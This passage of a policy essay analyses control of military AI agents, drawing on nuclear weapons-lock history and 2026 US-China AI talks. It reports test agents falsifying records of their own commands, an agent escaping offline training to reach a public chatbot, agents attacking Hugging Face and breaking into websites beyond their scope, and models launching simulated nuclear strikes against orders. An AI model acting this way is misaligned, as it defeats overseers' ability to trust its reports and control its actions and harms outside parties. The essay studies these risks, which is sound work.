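| Coded locks | High before a valid order, low after it |
| Command disablement | High, if the signal doesn't pass through the agent |

A nuclear designer would recognize the common requirement as isolation, which a timer in the agent's own software would lack.

Records need the same isolation. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands. These cases came from small tests, and the agents were apparently trying to fool the scorer rather than people. Designers of nuclear weapons haven't had to plan for this problem, because a warhead can't edit its own maintenance log. The owner of the munitions would need a recorder that the agent can't write to. Otherwise, the owner might investigate a bad attack using records that the agent had falsified.

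People also need time to act on a warning. Mint reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but stopping the training run took about two and a half hours. The 20 munitions would have finished their attack by then. Disabling them automatically would be faster, but somebody would have to define the trigger in advance.

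### Whether military systems resemble these agents

None of these agents was part of a weapon, and most of the evidence comes from tests, often with safeguards switched off. The best-known military example is a thought experiment. In 2023 an American Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that killed its operator because he kept stopping it from earning points, then clarified that the simulation had never been run.

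A skeptic could also say that the agents were only doing what people had told them to, since developers gave them hard or impossible tasks and rewarded persistence. This is a good explanation, but it isn't very reassuring, because following a badly written task too literally is a form of misalignment, and many orders in war can't be carried out as written. The explanation also doesn't fully fit the Hugging Face attack, since the instructions ruled out other methods and many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

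Evidence from wargames is weaker. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which all five language models tested tended to escalate when they played national leaders, and a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's orders. Escalation alone may show only that nobody told the model how cautious to be, but disobeying orders is closer to misalignment. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects that these studies put AI in a position no leader would give it, because presidents rarely doubt their own judgment enough to hand over such an important decision, and autocrats are even less inclined to. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions.

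That is a strong objection to one scenario, but it doesn't apply to many other uses. How far the evidence from 2025 and 2026 applies to each use depends on whether the system plans over many steps, uses other software and can affect its own oversight.

The recognition model inside a munition may have learned the wrong cue for a launcher, but it can't recruit other munitions or rewrite its reports, so it is reasonable to treat its failures as accidents.

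Targeting aids fall in between, because a person still decides but mostly chooses from the options the software offers. AI Frontiers notes that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, using AI to help sort through potential targets. At that pace, about 360 targets a day, reviewers may not notice for some time that the software consistently favors targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter.

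The planning agent resembles the tested agents more closely, because it works toward a goal through other software with nobody approving each step. The closest match is probably an agent for military cyber operations. Like the agents in the ExploitGym and AISI tests, it would have much the same job of breaking into computer systems, and its owner would have good reason to switch off the filters that stop a commercial model from doing so. If it attacked the wrong network, the victim could mistake the attack for a deliberate act of war.

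General-purpose agents may also enter armies through support roles such as medicine and logistics, which make up more than 90% of military jobs, according to AI Frontiers. An agent that orders spare parts could cause trouble, even though it isn't a weapon, if it runs on the same network as the planning agent and has been told to get the parts by any means necessary.

### Help with a problem neither side has solved

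The harm from misalignment depends on what the agent pursues. If it wastes munitions on wrecks, it hurts only its owner, and a rival that learns of the flaw could park more wrecks in the square. But if it attacks a barracks to draw out launchers, it hurts the rival and may start a war.

Agents on a network can also harm people far from any battlefield. Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test, and the people targeted in the AISI runs were strangers. A signed square limits where a munition can fly but not whom the agent directing it can contact.

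An owner gains nothing from an agent that ignores its wishes, but it may not know how to correct the agent. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs caused such misbehavior and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause. OpenAI has the model, the training records and some of the world's best-paid engineers, but according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it still has to find out what made GPT-6.1 Astra worse. An army that buys a model would know less, and it may not even know that it has a problem if the agent conceals its behavior.

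Outside help is more valuable for misalignment than for a faulty navigation sensor, but it is also harder to find because the state offering help may not have a solution itself.

Partial fixes for misalignment can make a weapon more effective. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra got better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits, and that OpenAI finds it hard to balance the two. A general has the same problem, because he doesn't want an agent that stops whenever a road is blocked, or one that goes through a hospital to get around the roadblock. A method that produced an agent with good judgment would solve his problem and give him a more effective weapon. In the example with six launchers, the better agent would save 14 munitions for later use.

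Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that better alignment and control methods are not a long-term competitive advantage, and that the United States might benefit from publishing them even if China did not reciprocate. This is persuasive for commercial models, especially since Chinese companies release many of theirs for anyone to use. It is less persuasive for weapons, where published methods could give a rival's commanders the reliable obedience they lack.

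Alignment also doesn't protect a rival from the owner's intentions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false and reported it as false, against procedure. An agent trained to follow procedure would have passed the warning on. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI can leave room for such disobedience, and suggest that each country may be safer if its adversaries keep people in control. The offering state would like the rival's agent to obey its commanders except when they order an attack on the offering state, but the rival will not install that exception.

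Methods for detecting and stopping bad behavior avoid some of this conflict. A monitor that halts the agent when its reports don't match its actions doesn't teach the agent to plan better attacks. However, the owner could switch off the monitor in a war, like any other cutoff.

Diagnosing a particular agent requires disclosing much more. Wijk and colleagues needed raw reasoning from about 1,300 agents, a copy of 1.2 million message board entries and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and they still could not answer some important questions. No army would give a rival that much information about a planning agent that directs weapons.

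A rival could instead give the owner a set of tests to run privately on an isolated machine. The owner wouldn't have to share the results, and the tests need not mention launchers or munitions. But the models may learn to recognize widely circulated tests, so the two states would have to keep writing new ones.

Warnings about training methods could be just as useful. Developers in both countries train agents in broadly similar ways, so a kind of reward that teaches American agents to hide their mistakes may well do the same to Chinese ones. But such a warning would reveal something about how the sender trains its models, and the receiving state would have to believe that its rival wasn't trying to talk it out of a method that works.

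## What states have asked for, accepted and refused

A warning about training methods does little good if the state receiving it thinks its rival is lying, and reasoning about 20 invented munitions can't show how often rivals trust each other that much. The nuclear record offers some evidence, because governments have asked rivals for help controlling their own weapons, and have sometimes accepted help and sometimes refused it. The record on AI is much shorter and consists mostly of talks.

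The main study of the nuclear record is *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding drew on 20 interviews to compare four cases in which the United States could have helped another country look after its nuclear weapons.

### Four nuclear cases

In 1962 and 1963, American officials shared the concept of permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union, but not the hardware. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the locks in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. Soviet engineers could learn that such a lock was possible and that the Americans thought it worth having, but they had to design their own.

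In the 1990s China asked the United States for permissive action links (PALs) themselves, not just the concept, but the United States didn't supply any. Ding connects these requests with Chinese leaders' doubts about the army's loyalty. In May 1989 they had ordered the army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the commander of the 38th Group Army, one of its best units, refused to lead his troops there. His refusal may have made them wonder whether another general would act without orders.

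Pakistan became a concern after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it had nuclear weapons, militant groups and a government that had come to power in a coup. Pakistani officials were interested in PALs but feared that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapons. The Americans also had objections, including the worry about higher readiness. Pakistan eventually accepted roughly $100 million of simpler help, such as helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material, and training.

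Russia accepted the most help. When the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of warheads had to travel by rail from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to Russian depots, when the Russian government could barely pay the guards. The United States provided armored blankets to protect the warheads from bullets, and equipment to make the railcars safer. Later, American and Russian engineers jointly developed technology for monitoring warheads, which brought foreigners closer to the weapons than the earlier aid had.

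### The same cases sorted by cause

Ding treats unauthorized use as a security problem. That is a common way to use the word, but it puts a mutinous general in the same category as a thief, and a ruler may care about one much more than the other. Sorted by cause instead, the cases look different:

| Case | Ground | Request | Offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | Use control | None; the Americans took the initiative | The concept of a coded lock | The concept reached Moscow |
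| China, 1990s | Use control | PALs | None | No transfer |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Use control | Interest in PALs, with fear of a kill switch | No PALs | No transfer |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Security | Help with guarding weapons and material | About $100 million in equipment and training | Pakistan accepted |
| Russia, 1990s | Safety and security | Help with moving and storing warheads | Protective equipment | Russia accepted |
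| Russia, 1990s and later | Mainly security | Cooperation between laboratories | Joint work on warhead monitoring | Russia accepted |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. An armored blanket protects a warhead from both an attacker's bullet and a careless guard's, so it belongs to both safety and security. Pakistan's interest in locks may have had more to do with militants stealing a weapon than with its own officers using one without authorization. A PAL guards against both, and a government can ask for one without saying which it fears.

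Even so, sorting the cases this way shows a gap between what states wanted and what they received, which Ding's broader category hides. China and Pakistan both showed interest in use control, but neither received a device for it. Apart from the concept that went to Moscow, the help that arrived was for safety and security. The requests suggest that use control is the ground that interests rivals most, though it would appear to interest them least if one counted only completed deals.

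Misalignment doesn't appear in the table at all, since a warhead has no goals of its own.

### Ideas, equipment and parts of the weapon

Ding attributes these outcomes mainly to the technology. A simple idea is easy to share. Once a Soviet engineer heard that a weapon could require a code, he understood most of what McNaughton had to tell him. A device built into the weapon also requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Engineers usually pass it on by working side by side, which is difficult if their governments are preparing for war with each other.

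A modern permissive action link (PAL) sits deep inside the warhead, so the engineer who installs this lock must know which circuits a thief would attack, how the lock will behave during launch, and whether it might stop an authorized detonation. An engineer can't learn these things about a Chinese warhead from a drawing of an American lock. Either the Americans must learn a good deal about the Chinese design, or the Chinese must learn enough about American designs to develop the lock themselves.

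The receiving state has to trust that the lock has no kill switch, and the offering state has to trust that the other isn't using questions about locks to learn about warheads. American trust in China was already limited, and it collapsed in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing information on American warhead designs. An exchange program between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ended around the same time.

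The monitoring project with Russia matters to Ding's argument because it took more than sharing a simple idea or shipping blankets. It followed years of visits, beginning in early 1992, between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Joint development also eases some of the fear of hidden access, since an engineer who helped build a sensor knows better what is inside it. But developing a sensor jointly is much slower than buying one, and Russia in the 1990s was unusually poor, unusually open and no longer sure that America was its enemy.

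In the running example, the rule that any two of three officers must approve a release fits in a paragraph, and the receiving state can program it without help. A second position sensor that disarms a munition outside its square is harder to share, because someone has to fit it to a particular airframe and fuze.

AI also complicates Ding's distinction. Building a good model takes a lot of tacit knowledge, such as knowing which training run to abandon. But some valuable techniques fit into a few lines of code, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned. A method for making an agent respect its orders could therefore be easier to hand over than a PAL, even though it affects the most sensitive part of the weapon. That would weaken the technical obstacle Ding describes but leave the political one, because the offering state would have less control over how else the rival used the method.

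### Wanted or merely transferable

Ding's explanation makes it hard to tell from these cases which reason persuades a rival. Suppose that ten states want help with use control and ten want help with security, equally badly, but a supplier can complete a transfer in only one of the use control cases and eight of the security cases, because locks have to be built into weapons and fences don't. An observer who counts the deals will wrongly conclude that states care eight times as much about theft as about unauthorized use by their own forces.

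The actual cases have the same weakness:

| Ground | Ideas, and equipment outside the weapon | Devices built into the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Russia and Pakistan accepted equipment | No case |
| Use control | The concept reached the Soviet Union | China and Pakistan showed interest but received none |

Comparing the two entries on the right would be useful, but one is empty. If the United States had offered China a stronglink, a device that keeps lightning from arming a warhead, China's reaction would have shown whether it objected to foreign parts in general or wanted help with accidents less than help with disloyal officers. None of the four cases includes such an offer.

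Requests are better evidence of what a state wants than completed deals are, because a state can ask for something that nobody will give it. But asking for PALs is also a good way to start a conversation about warhead design, so American officials had reason to wonder whether China wanted the locks or the design information. Pakistan's acceptance of helicopters, which any army can use, shows less about its fear of theft than buying bunker doors would have. A government can ask for better fences without admitting anything, but asking for locks hints that it distrusts its officers, and asking for help with accidents suggests that it has had some. States may want locks and help with accidents more often than they say, because asking is embarrassing.

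The Chinese request is still fairly persuasive, because it was embarrassing in this way and had an obvious cause. Recent alarm prompted all four cases. American officials spread the idea of the lock soon after the Cuban missile crisis, China became interested after Tiananmen, Pakistan's weapons caused wide concern after September 11, and Russia needed blankets because the Soviet Union had collapsed. A state's interest in a particular reason for control may therefore depend more on what frightened it last than on a settled ranking of dangers, and it may fade before engineers have finished negotiating.

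China's later behavior gives a little more evidence about security. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the cooperation that followed the political opening in the early 1970s. China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security, and was eager to learn from the Americans, who were far ahead and keen to resume contacts that the 1949 revolution had interrupted.

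In January 2011 the United States and China agreed to set up a center near Beijing to train people and test equipment for nuclear security. It covers the protection and accounting of nuclear material, detection, and emergency response. Between 2014 and 2020, a Stanford University center also worked with Chinese nuclear experts on topics such as defending against nuclear and radiological terrorism (Brandt and Hecker, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, 2023).

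China therefore accepted help with security from the same country that had refused it locks. This is consistent with a strong interest in stopping terrorists, but it fits equally well with the explanation based on what could be transferred, because the help stayed well away from Chinese warheads. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. The center opened ten years ago, and in July 2026 it hosted unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, in a series that began in 2018.

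### Promises about military AI

On military AI, the public record of the United States and China contains no equivalent of the armored blankets or even of the request for PALs. It contains promises, refusals to promise, and talks, and much of it is about civilian systems:

| Occasion | Subject | Closest ground | What the two governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Misalignment and safety | Affirmed human control over use |
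| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI in general | Mainly safety and use control | Declined to endorse a declaration |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI in general, mostly civilian | Not specified | Announced a dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military decisions | Misalignment and safety | Reached an understanding, according to an American official |

In the Lima statement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses safety and misalignment more than use control. It does more to guard against a machine that launches a missile because of a false warning (a safety failure) or a goal nobody intended (misalignment). Use control concerns which humans may fire, and a rebellious colonel who launched a missile by hand would still satisfy the statement.

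The promise was also easy to make. Judging by the procurement notices that AI Frontiers cited, China's military wasn't seeking AI for nuclear decisions, and American policy already kept a person in charge of them. When a state promises not to do something it wasn't planning to do, it reveals little about how much it fears the danger. Still, the statement may have some value if later leaders feel bound by it when AI is more capable and they are more tempted to use it for these decisions.

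The third international summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, produced a declaration covering human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Thirty-five of the 85 countries that attended endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons already has similar requirements, so the Americans were declining to affirm internationally much of what they tell their own officers to do, not rejecting safety or use control. They had endorsed the outcomes of the two earlier summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, while China had endorsed only the first. Attitudes to international commitments changed between these meetings, but neither country's need for well-tested weapons changed much. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President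 Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which his administration calls super intelligence, or SI.

Trump was more willing to deal with Xi directly. The two met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

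The main military result of the Shenzhen meeting came out the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

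Bessent stated two different rules in the same sentence and may not have noticed the difference. If a person must be involved in any military decision, somebody has to consider each of the about 360 targets that American forces struck daily early in the war with Iran. If the rule covers only major operations, one person could approve the campaign and leave the rest to software.

The planning agent in the running example would probably comply with either one. A commander releases the 20 munitions, so a human is involved, and few governments would call 20 small drones a major military action. The agent could still choose 14 buses as targets. To prevent that, the understanding would have to specify which decisions the person makes and how much time and information the person gets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders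 under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's military wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to keep any such limits loose.

There is also some doubt about what Xi agreed to. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The passage lists this alongside cooperation on drugs and online fraud and doesn't mention weapons. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted shortly after the meeting that Washington had yet to publish its own account. As of November 28, neither government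 had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent's account could still be accurate, since Xi had accepted a narrower commitment on nuclear weapons two years earlier, and vague language about human control suits both governments. But for now, the evidence that China wants limits on conventional military AI is mostly one American official's summary of a private conversation.

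### Talks about civilian AI

The official dialogue between the United States and China has a different subject. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI in September 2026 during consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent led the American team and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade, led the Chinese team; neither commands troops. An earlier attempt in Geneva in May 2024 produced little. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions.

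This time the leaders made the talks a standing arrangement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, also quotes the Chinese version. The two versions are nearly identical, except that only the Chinese one uses the word AI.

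Describing his hopes for the dialogue on November 10, Bessent says in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two sides expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Of these, pre-release testing comes closest to technical help. It could reduce accidents and misalignment in commercial models, some of which armies will adopt, so it has some bearing on military AI. But a test of whether a chatbot deceives its users doesn't show how a planning agent behaves when an enemy jams its radio, and neither government has offered to discuss that behavior.

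The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next exchange for November 27. It is unconfirmed whether the exchange took place that day. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen eight days earlier, but that was not the working-level exchange they had promised. The confirmed date shows that both governments still intended to meet less than two weeks after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. That is mildly encouraging, though an agenda, a list of participants or a second date would be better evidence.

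The incident channel is the more interesting of the two projects because it resembles something the United States and the Soviet Union accepted during the Cold War. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use, but only as it considered necessary. The agreement thus covered safety and use control in a few sentences and gave neither government control over the other's weapons.

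The 2026 announcements don't define "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. His examples involve different grounds for control. A stolen model is a security failure, and the owner may want to hide it from everyone, especially a rival who might be the thief. A market crash caused by faulty trading software is an accident, which both countries would probably report because both would lose money. An intrusion could be the result of misalignment, sabotage or an ordinary attack by the same government that is apologizing for it.

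The channel would probably matter most for the last kind. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In an article that The Straits Times cites, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure instead, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the breach wasn't a deliberate attack.

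A message alone might not convince Beijing that an intrusion was the work of a stray agent. Suppose Beijing thinks the intrusion is equally likely to be stray or deliberate, and that Washington would call to say it was stray 90% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if the attack were deliberate. After a call, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls only from 50% to 40%, because a deliberate attacker could easily lie. An offer to shut the agent down while Chinese engineers watch their own network would be more convincing, since a deliberate attacker would lose something by doing so. The channel would therefore work better if the two governments agreed in advance what evidence to send with the message.

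The channel requires no transfer of technology, though. It also fits the nuclear pattern in another way, because a recent scare helped to produce a simple measure, as with the coded locks in 1962. Washington and Beijing announced the channel only weeks after OpenAI and other companies had disclosed what their agents had done.

### What the experts put first

Expert proposals are often more specific than governments' statements. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, among them Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or persistently deceive its makers and regulators. Unapproved self-copying, power-seeking and deception are forms of misalignment, and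 cyberattacks could be too if nobody ordered them. Only the limit on helping design weapons clearly concerns human misuse. A follow-up meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 focused even more on keeping advanced AI under human control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives more space to non-state misuse. It compares dangerous AI to fissile material and argues that rival powers share an interest in keeping it from terrorists. It also expects states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. These ideas are hard to combine, because security against terrorists also hinders state saboteurs. Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, has since moved toward concern about misalignment. VOA reports that in November 2026 he published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of systems far more capable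 than people.

The Chinese government has also called for joint efforts to stop terrorists, extremists and organized criminals from misusing AI, in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. China accepted American help with nuclear security on similar grounds. In both cases, neither government has to treat the other as the danger.

Terrorist misuse of AI, however, isn't quite a security failure in the sense used for weapons, because someone who asks a public chatbot how to make a virus hasn't stolen or tampered with anything. The remedy is to test and restrict commercial products, or to stop publishing the most dangerous models, neither of which would make munitions safer. A militia stealing the planning agent would be a security failure, but it gets much less attention in these proposals, perhaps because discussing it would require both sides to say something about how they guard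 their military software.

The proposals may therefore have the same bias as the nuclear deals. Experts put misuse and loss of control first partly because they believe these are the worst dangers, and partly because Chinese and American scientists can discuss them without revealing secrets or accusing each other's armies. A Chinese professor who proposed joint work on preventing mutiny would damage their career, so the absence of use control from the experts' lists isn't good evidence that Chinese leaders have stopped worrying about their generals.

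Some experts do discuss weapons. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants have worked on a common glossary, which is useful when two governments can't agree on what to call the technology. RAND concludes from the PAL case that past contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. Ding's Russian case supports this, because the joint monitoring project came after years of laboratory visits.

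The conditions for such visits are worse than they were in the 1990s. In Hecker's account, America was confident then and China had a lot to learn. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in The Straits Times that confidence in an American lead has again made the United States, now under Trump, willing to talk, although Chan considers any arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But the lead in AI is a matter of months, unlike the lead the United States had in nuclear technology, and Bessent has called this AI lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. American officials who share his view will find it hard to send their best engineers to Beijing, and the Chinese may not think they need to be taught.

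## Which ground gives a rival the strongest reason to welcome help

Whether a state welcomes help depends on how the help reaches it as well as on which failure the help prevents. Chinese engineers who don't want American teachers, for example, may still read an American paper. The nuclear record mixes these two factors, but counting the benefits and drawbacks separately for each state makes the factors easier to tell apart.

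### Two conditions for help

Help requires one state willing to give it and another willing to accept it. The two conditions below are a simplification for comparing the four grounds and don't come from any published model. They treat each state as a single decision maker, which no state is.

The receiving state accepts if:

(p − q) × L > secrets + hidden access + embarrassment

L is the loss the receiving state would suffer from the failure. The chance of failure is p if the state relies on its own efforts and q if it also takes the help. The drawbacks on the right are the secrets the state exposes, the hidden access it fears and the political embarrassment of needing a rival.

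The offering state makes an offer if:

(p − q) × S > rival's military gain + own exposure

S is the spillover from the same failure. Exposure includes the secrets it gives away and the chances to spy that it gives up.

In both conditions, p is the chance that remains after the owner has done what it can alone. Suppose a failure has a 10% chance today, the owner would cut that to 4% alone, and foreign help would bring it to 3%. The help then accounts for one point of the seven-point reduction.

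Suppose a ruler fears that a mutinous commander will use the 20 munitions against him, a loss of 100. A rival offers a lock that makes this two percentage points less likely, so the lock is worth 2 to him. Installing it would expose secrets, a loss of 1, and cause embarrassment, a loss of 0.5. The ruler also sees a 3% chance that the lock contains a hidden switch, which would mean a loss of 50 in a war, so he counts this risk as a loss of 1.5. The losses total 3, which is more than the lock is worth, so he refuses.

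The rival also publishes an article on requiring approval from any two of three officers. Following it makes a mutiny only one point less likely, so it is worth 1. But the ruler's own engineers write the software and nobody knows they have read the article, so the risk that the advice contains a subtle flaw reduces that value by perhaps 0.2. He accepts the advice, for a net gain of 0.8.

The lock prevents twice as much mutiny as the article, but the ruler is better off with the article. Both kinds of help address the same ground, so in this case the outcome depends on the form of the help.

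Building the lock jointly might not solve the problem. If the ruler's engineers take part, his estimate of the chance of a hidden switch could fall from 3% to 1%, reducing his expected loss by 1. But foreign engineers would learn more about the munition, and if that raises the expected loss from exposed secrets from 1 to 1.5, the total is still 2.5.

The offering state may have the opposite preference. Suppose it would lose only 30 from a mutiny in the rival's army, because most mutineers march on their own capital. The lock is worth 0.6 to it and the article 0.3. If it loses 0.2 by providing the lock and 0.1 by providing the article, its net gains are 0.4 and 0.2, so it would rather provide the lock, even if it has no plan to hide anything inside. But the ruler can't see its motives and will be suspicious if it keeps recommending the lock over the article.

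The offering state could add something else the ruler wants, such as advanced chips, to make up his shortfall of 1. But he might take the chips and never install the lock. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes a similar argument against trading safety measures for looser American export controls, saying that a state that acts only as a concession to another won't make real progress on a hard technical problem.

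### A nuclear model of the same choice

Peter Feaver, who studied civilian control of nuclear weapons, had earlier modeled the offering state's choice with Emerson Niou in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996). They begin with the problem that denying a country critical materials to stop the spread of nuclear weapons makes any bomb it still builds more likely to be unsafe. The United States can keep up the pressure and hope the country gives up its weapons, attack before it gets them, or accept the weapons and help make them safer.

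In their models, the right option depends on whether Washington is purist or pragmatist about proliferation, and on the other country's size, affinity with the United States and tolerance for risk. It also depends on whether that country has no weapon yet, has one but has not begun deploying it, is deploying it, or has finished deploying it.

Most of these factors fit into the two conditions. Affinity affects how much a rival's military gain hurts the state giving help, which is why allies get help more easily than enemies. A ruler who tolerates risk values reducing it less. The purist has less to defend in military AI because no treaty forbids states from having it, although American limits on chip exports give purists something similar to defend.

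The two conditions don't account for the option to attack. An air strike is hardly an alternative to helping China with drone software, but sabotage might be. A state that thinks it can quietly disable its rival's planning agent will compare helping with sabotage as well as with doing nothing, so it will choose to help less often.

Feaver and Niou model relations with a small enemy such as North Korea as a signaling game, in which each side's actions may reveal what type of opponent it is. North Korea would most like no type of American government ever to attack, and the United States would most like no type of North Korean government ever to deploy. A state offered help with military AI faces a similar uncertainty, because it can't tell whether its rival wants fewer accidents or secret access to its weapons. Publication is useful evidence of the rival's motive. A rival that wants fewer accidents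 gives up little by publishing its methods for everyone, while one that wants secret access gets much less from publishing an article than from supplying a chip.

Four American officers went further than Feaver and Niou in recommending assistance. Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996), in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, argue that once a state has the bomb and other options have failed, American help could reduce accidental and unauthorized detonations. They also expect the help to give Washington leverage it could later use to slow or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons.

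That leverage benefits the offering state but is a drawback for the state receiving help. A ruler who expects advice on locks to turn into pressure over his arsenal will count that against the offer. If the officers wanted anyone to accept, they would have done better to leave the leverage out.

They also consider the objection that assistance encourages proliferation, and reply that it would come only after a state already had weapons. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a state that expects help later may be careless now. In the earlier example, an owner that could have reduced its risk from 10% to 4% might stay at 10% while it waits for foreign engineers. If the engineers then bring the risk to 3%, they seem to have removed seven points, though the owner could have removed six of those itself.

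The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts help with nuclear weapons, but no equivalent treaty covers drone software. American arms export rules generally forbid helping China with weapons, although they treat information already in the public domain much more leniently. Publishing articles is therefore also legally easier than supplying weapon locks.

### Which kinds of cooperation are cheapest

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety research. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, advance the rival's in particular, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by inserting a backdoor. The first two count toward the rival's military gain in the offering state's condition. Exposed information harms both states, and a backdoor is the hidden access that the receiving state fears.

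They apply these risks to four areas of research and judge verification and shared protocols less challenging for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations. They did not study weapons, so the examples below extend their categories to the 20 munitions:

| Area | Example with the munitions | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming that each munition runs the software its owner tested | Inspectors also learn about the hardware |
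| Protocols | A standard rule for approving a release | One state pushes a standard that suits itself |
| Infrastructure | A jointly built battlefield simulator | A backdoor, or use of the simulator to improve attacks |
| Evaluations | A test for whether the agent hides civilian vehicles | Methods that bring out a model's abilities also help it fight |

Verification is relatively safe because it checks a claim the owner has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the plane or insist on supplying its own. Similarly, the owner of the munitions could supply the computer that runs a software check.

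Evaluations can be risky. An evaluator needs techniques for finding out what a model can do, but anyone who learns them can use them to get better results from the model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks.

The order may change somewhat for weapons. The offering state would like to verify that the rival has not removed a cutoff it helped design, but this would mean inspecting live munitions, which would teach the rival nothing about its own weapon. Protocols are still low-risk, since a rule for approving a release doesn't require anyone to see the weapon. Bucknall and colleagues leave out the benefits of cooperation, so their comparison can't show whether the lowest-risk area is worth the effort. For example, a protocol that everyone accepts because it changes nothing would pass all four of their tests.

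They suggest addressing hidden access by developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Cryptography offers an encouraging precedent. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design for the new American encryption standard after cryptographers around the world had spent years trying to break the entries, and people in many countries trust the result. But China still has its own encryption standard, so openness can reduce suspicion without removing a state's wish to be independent.

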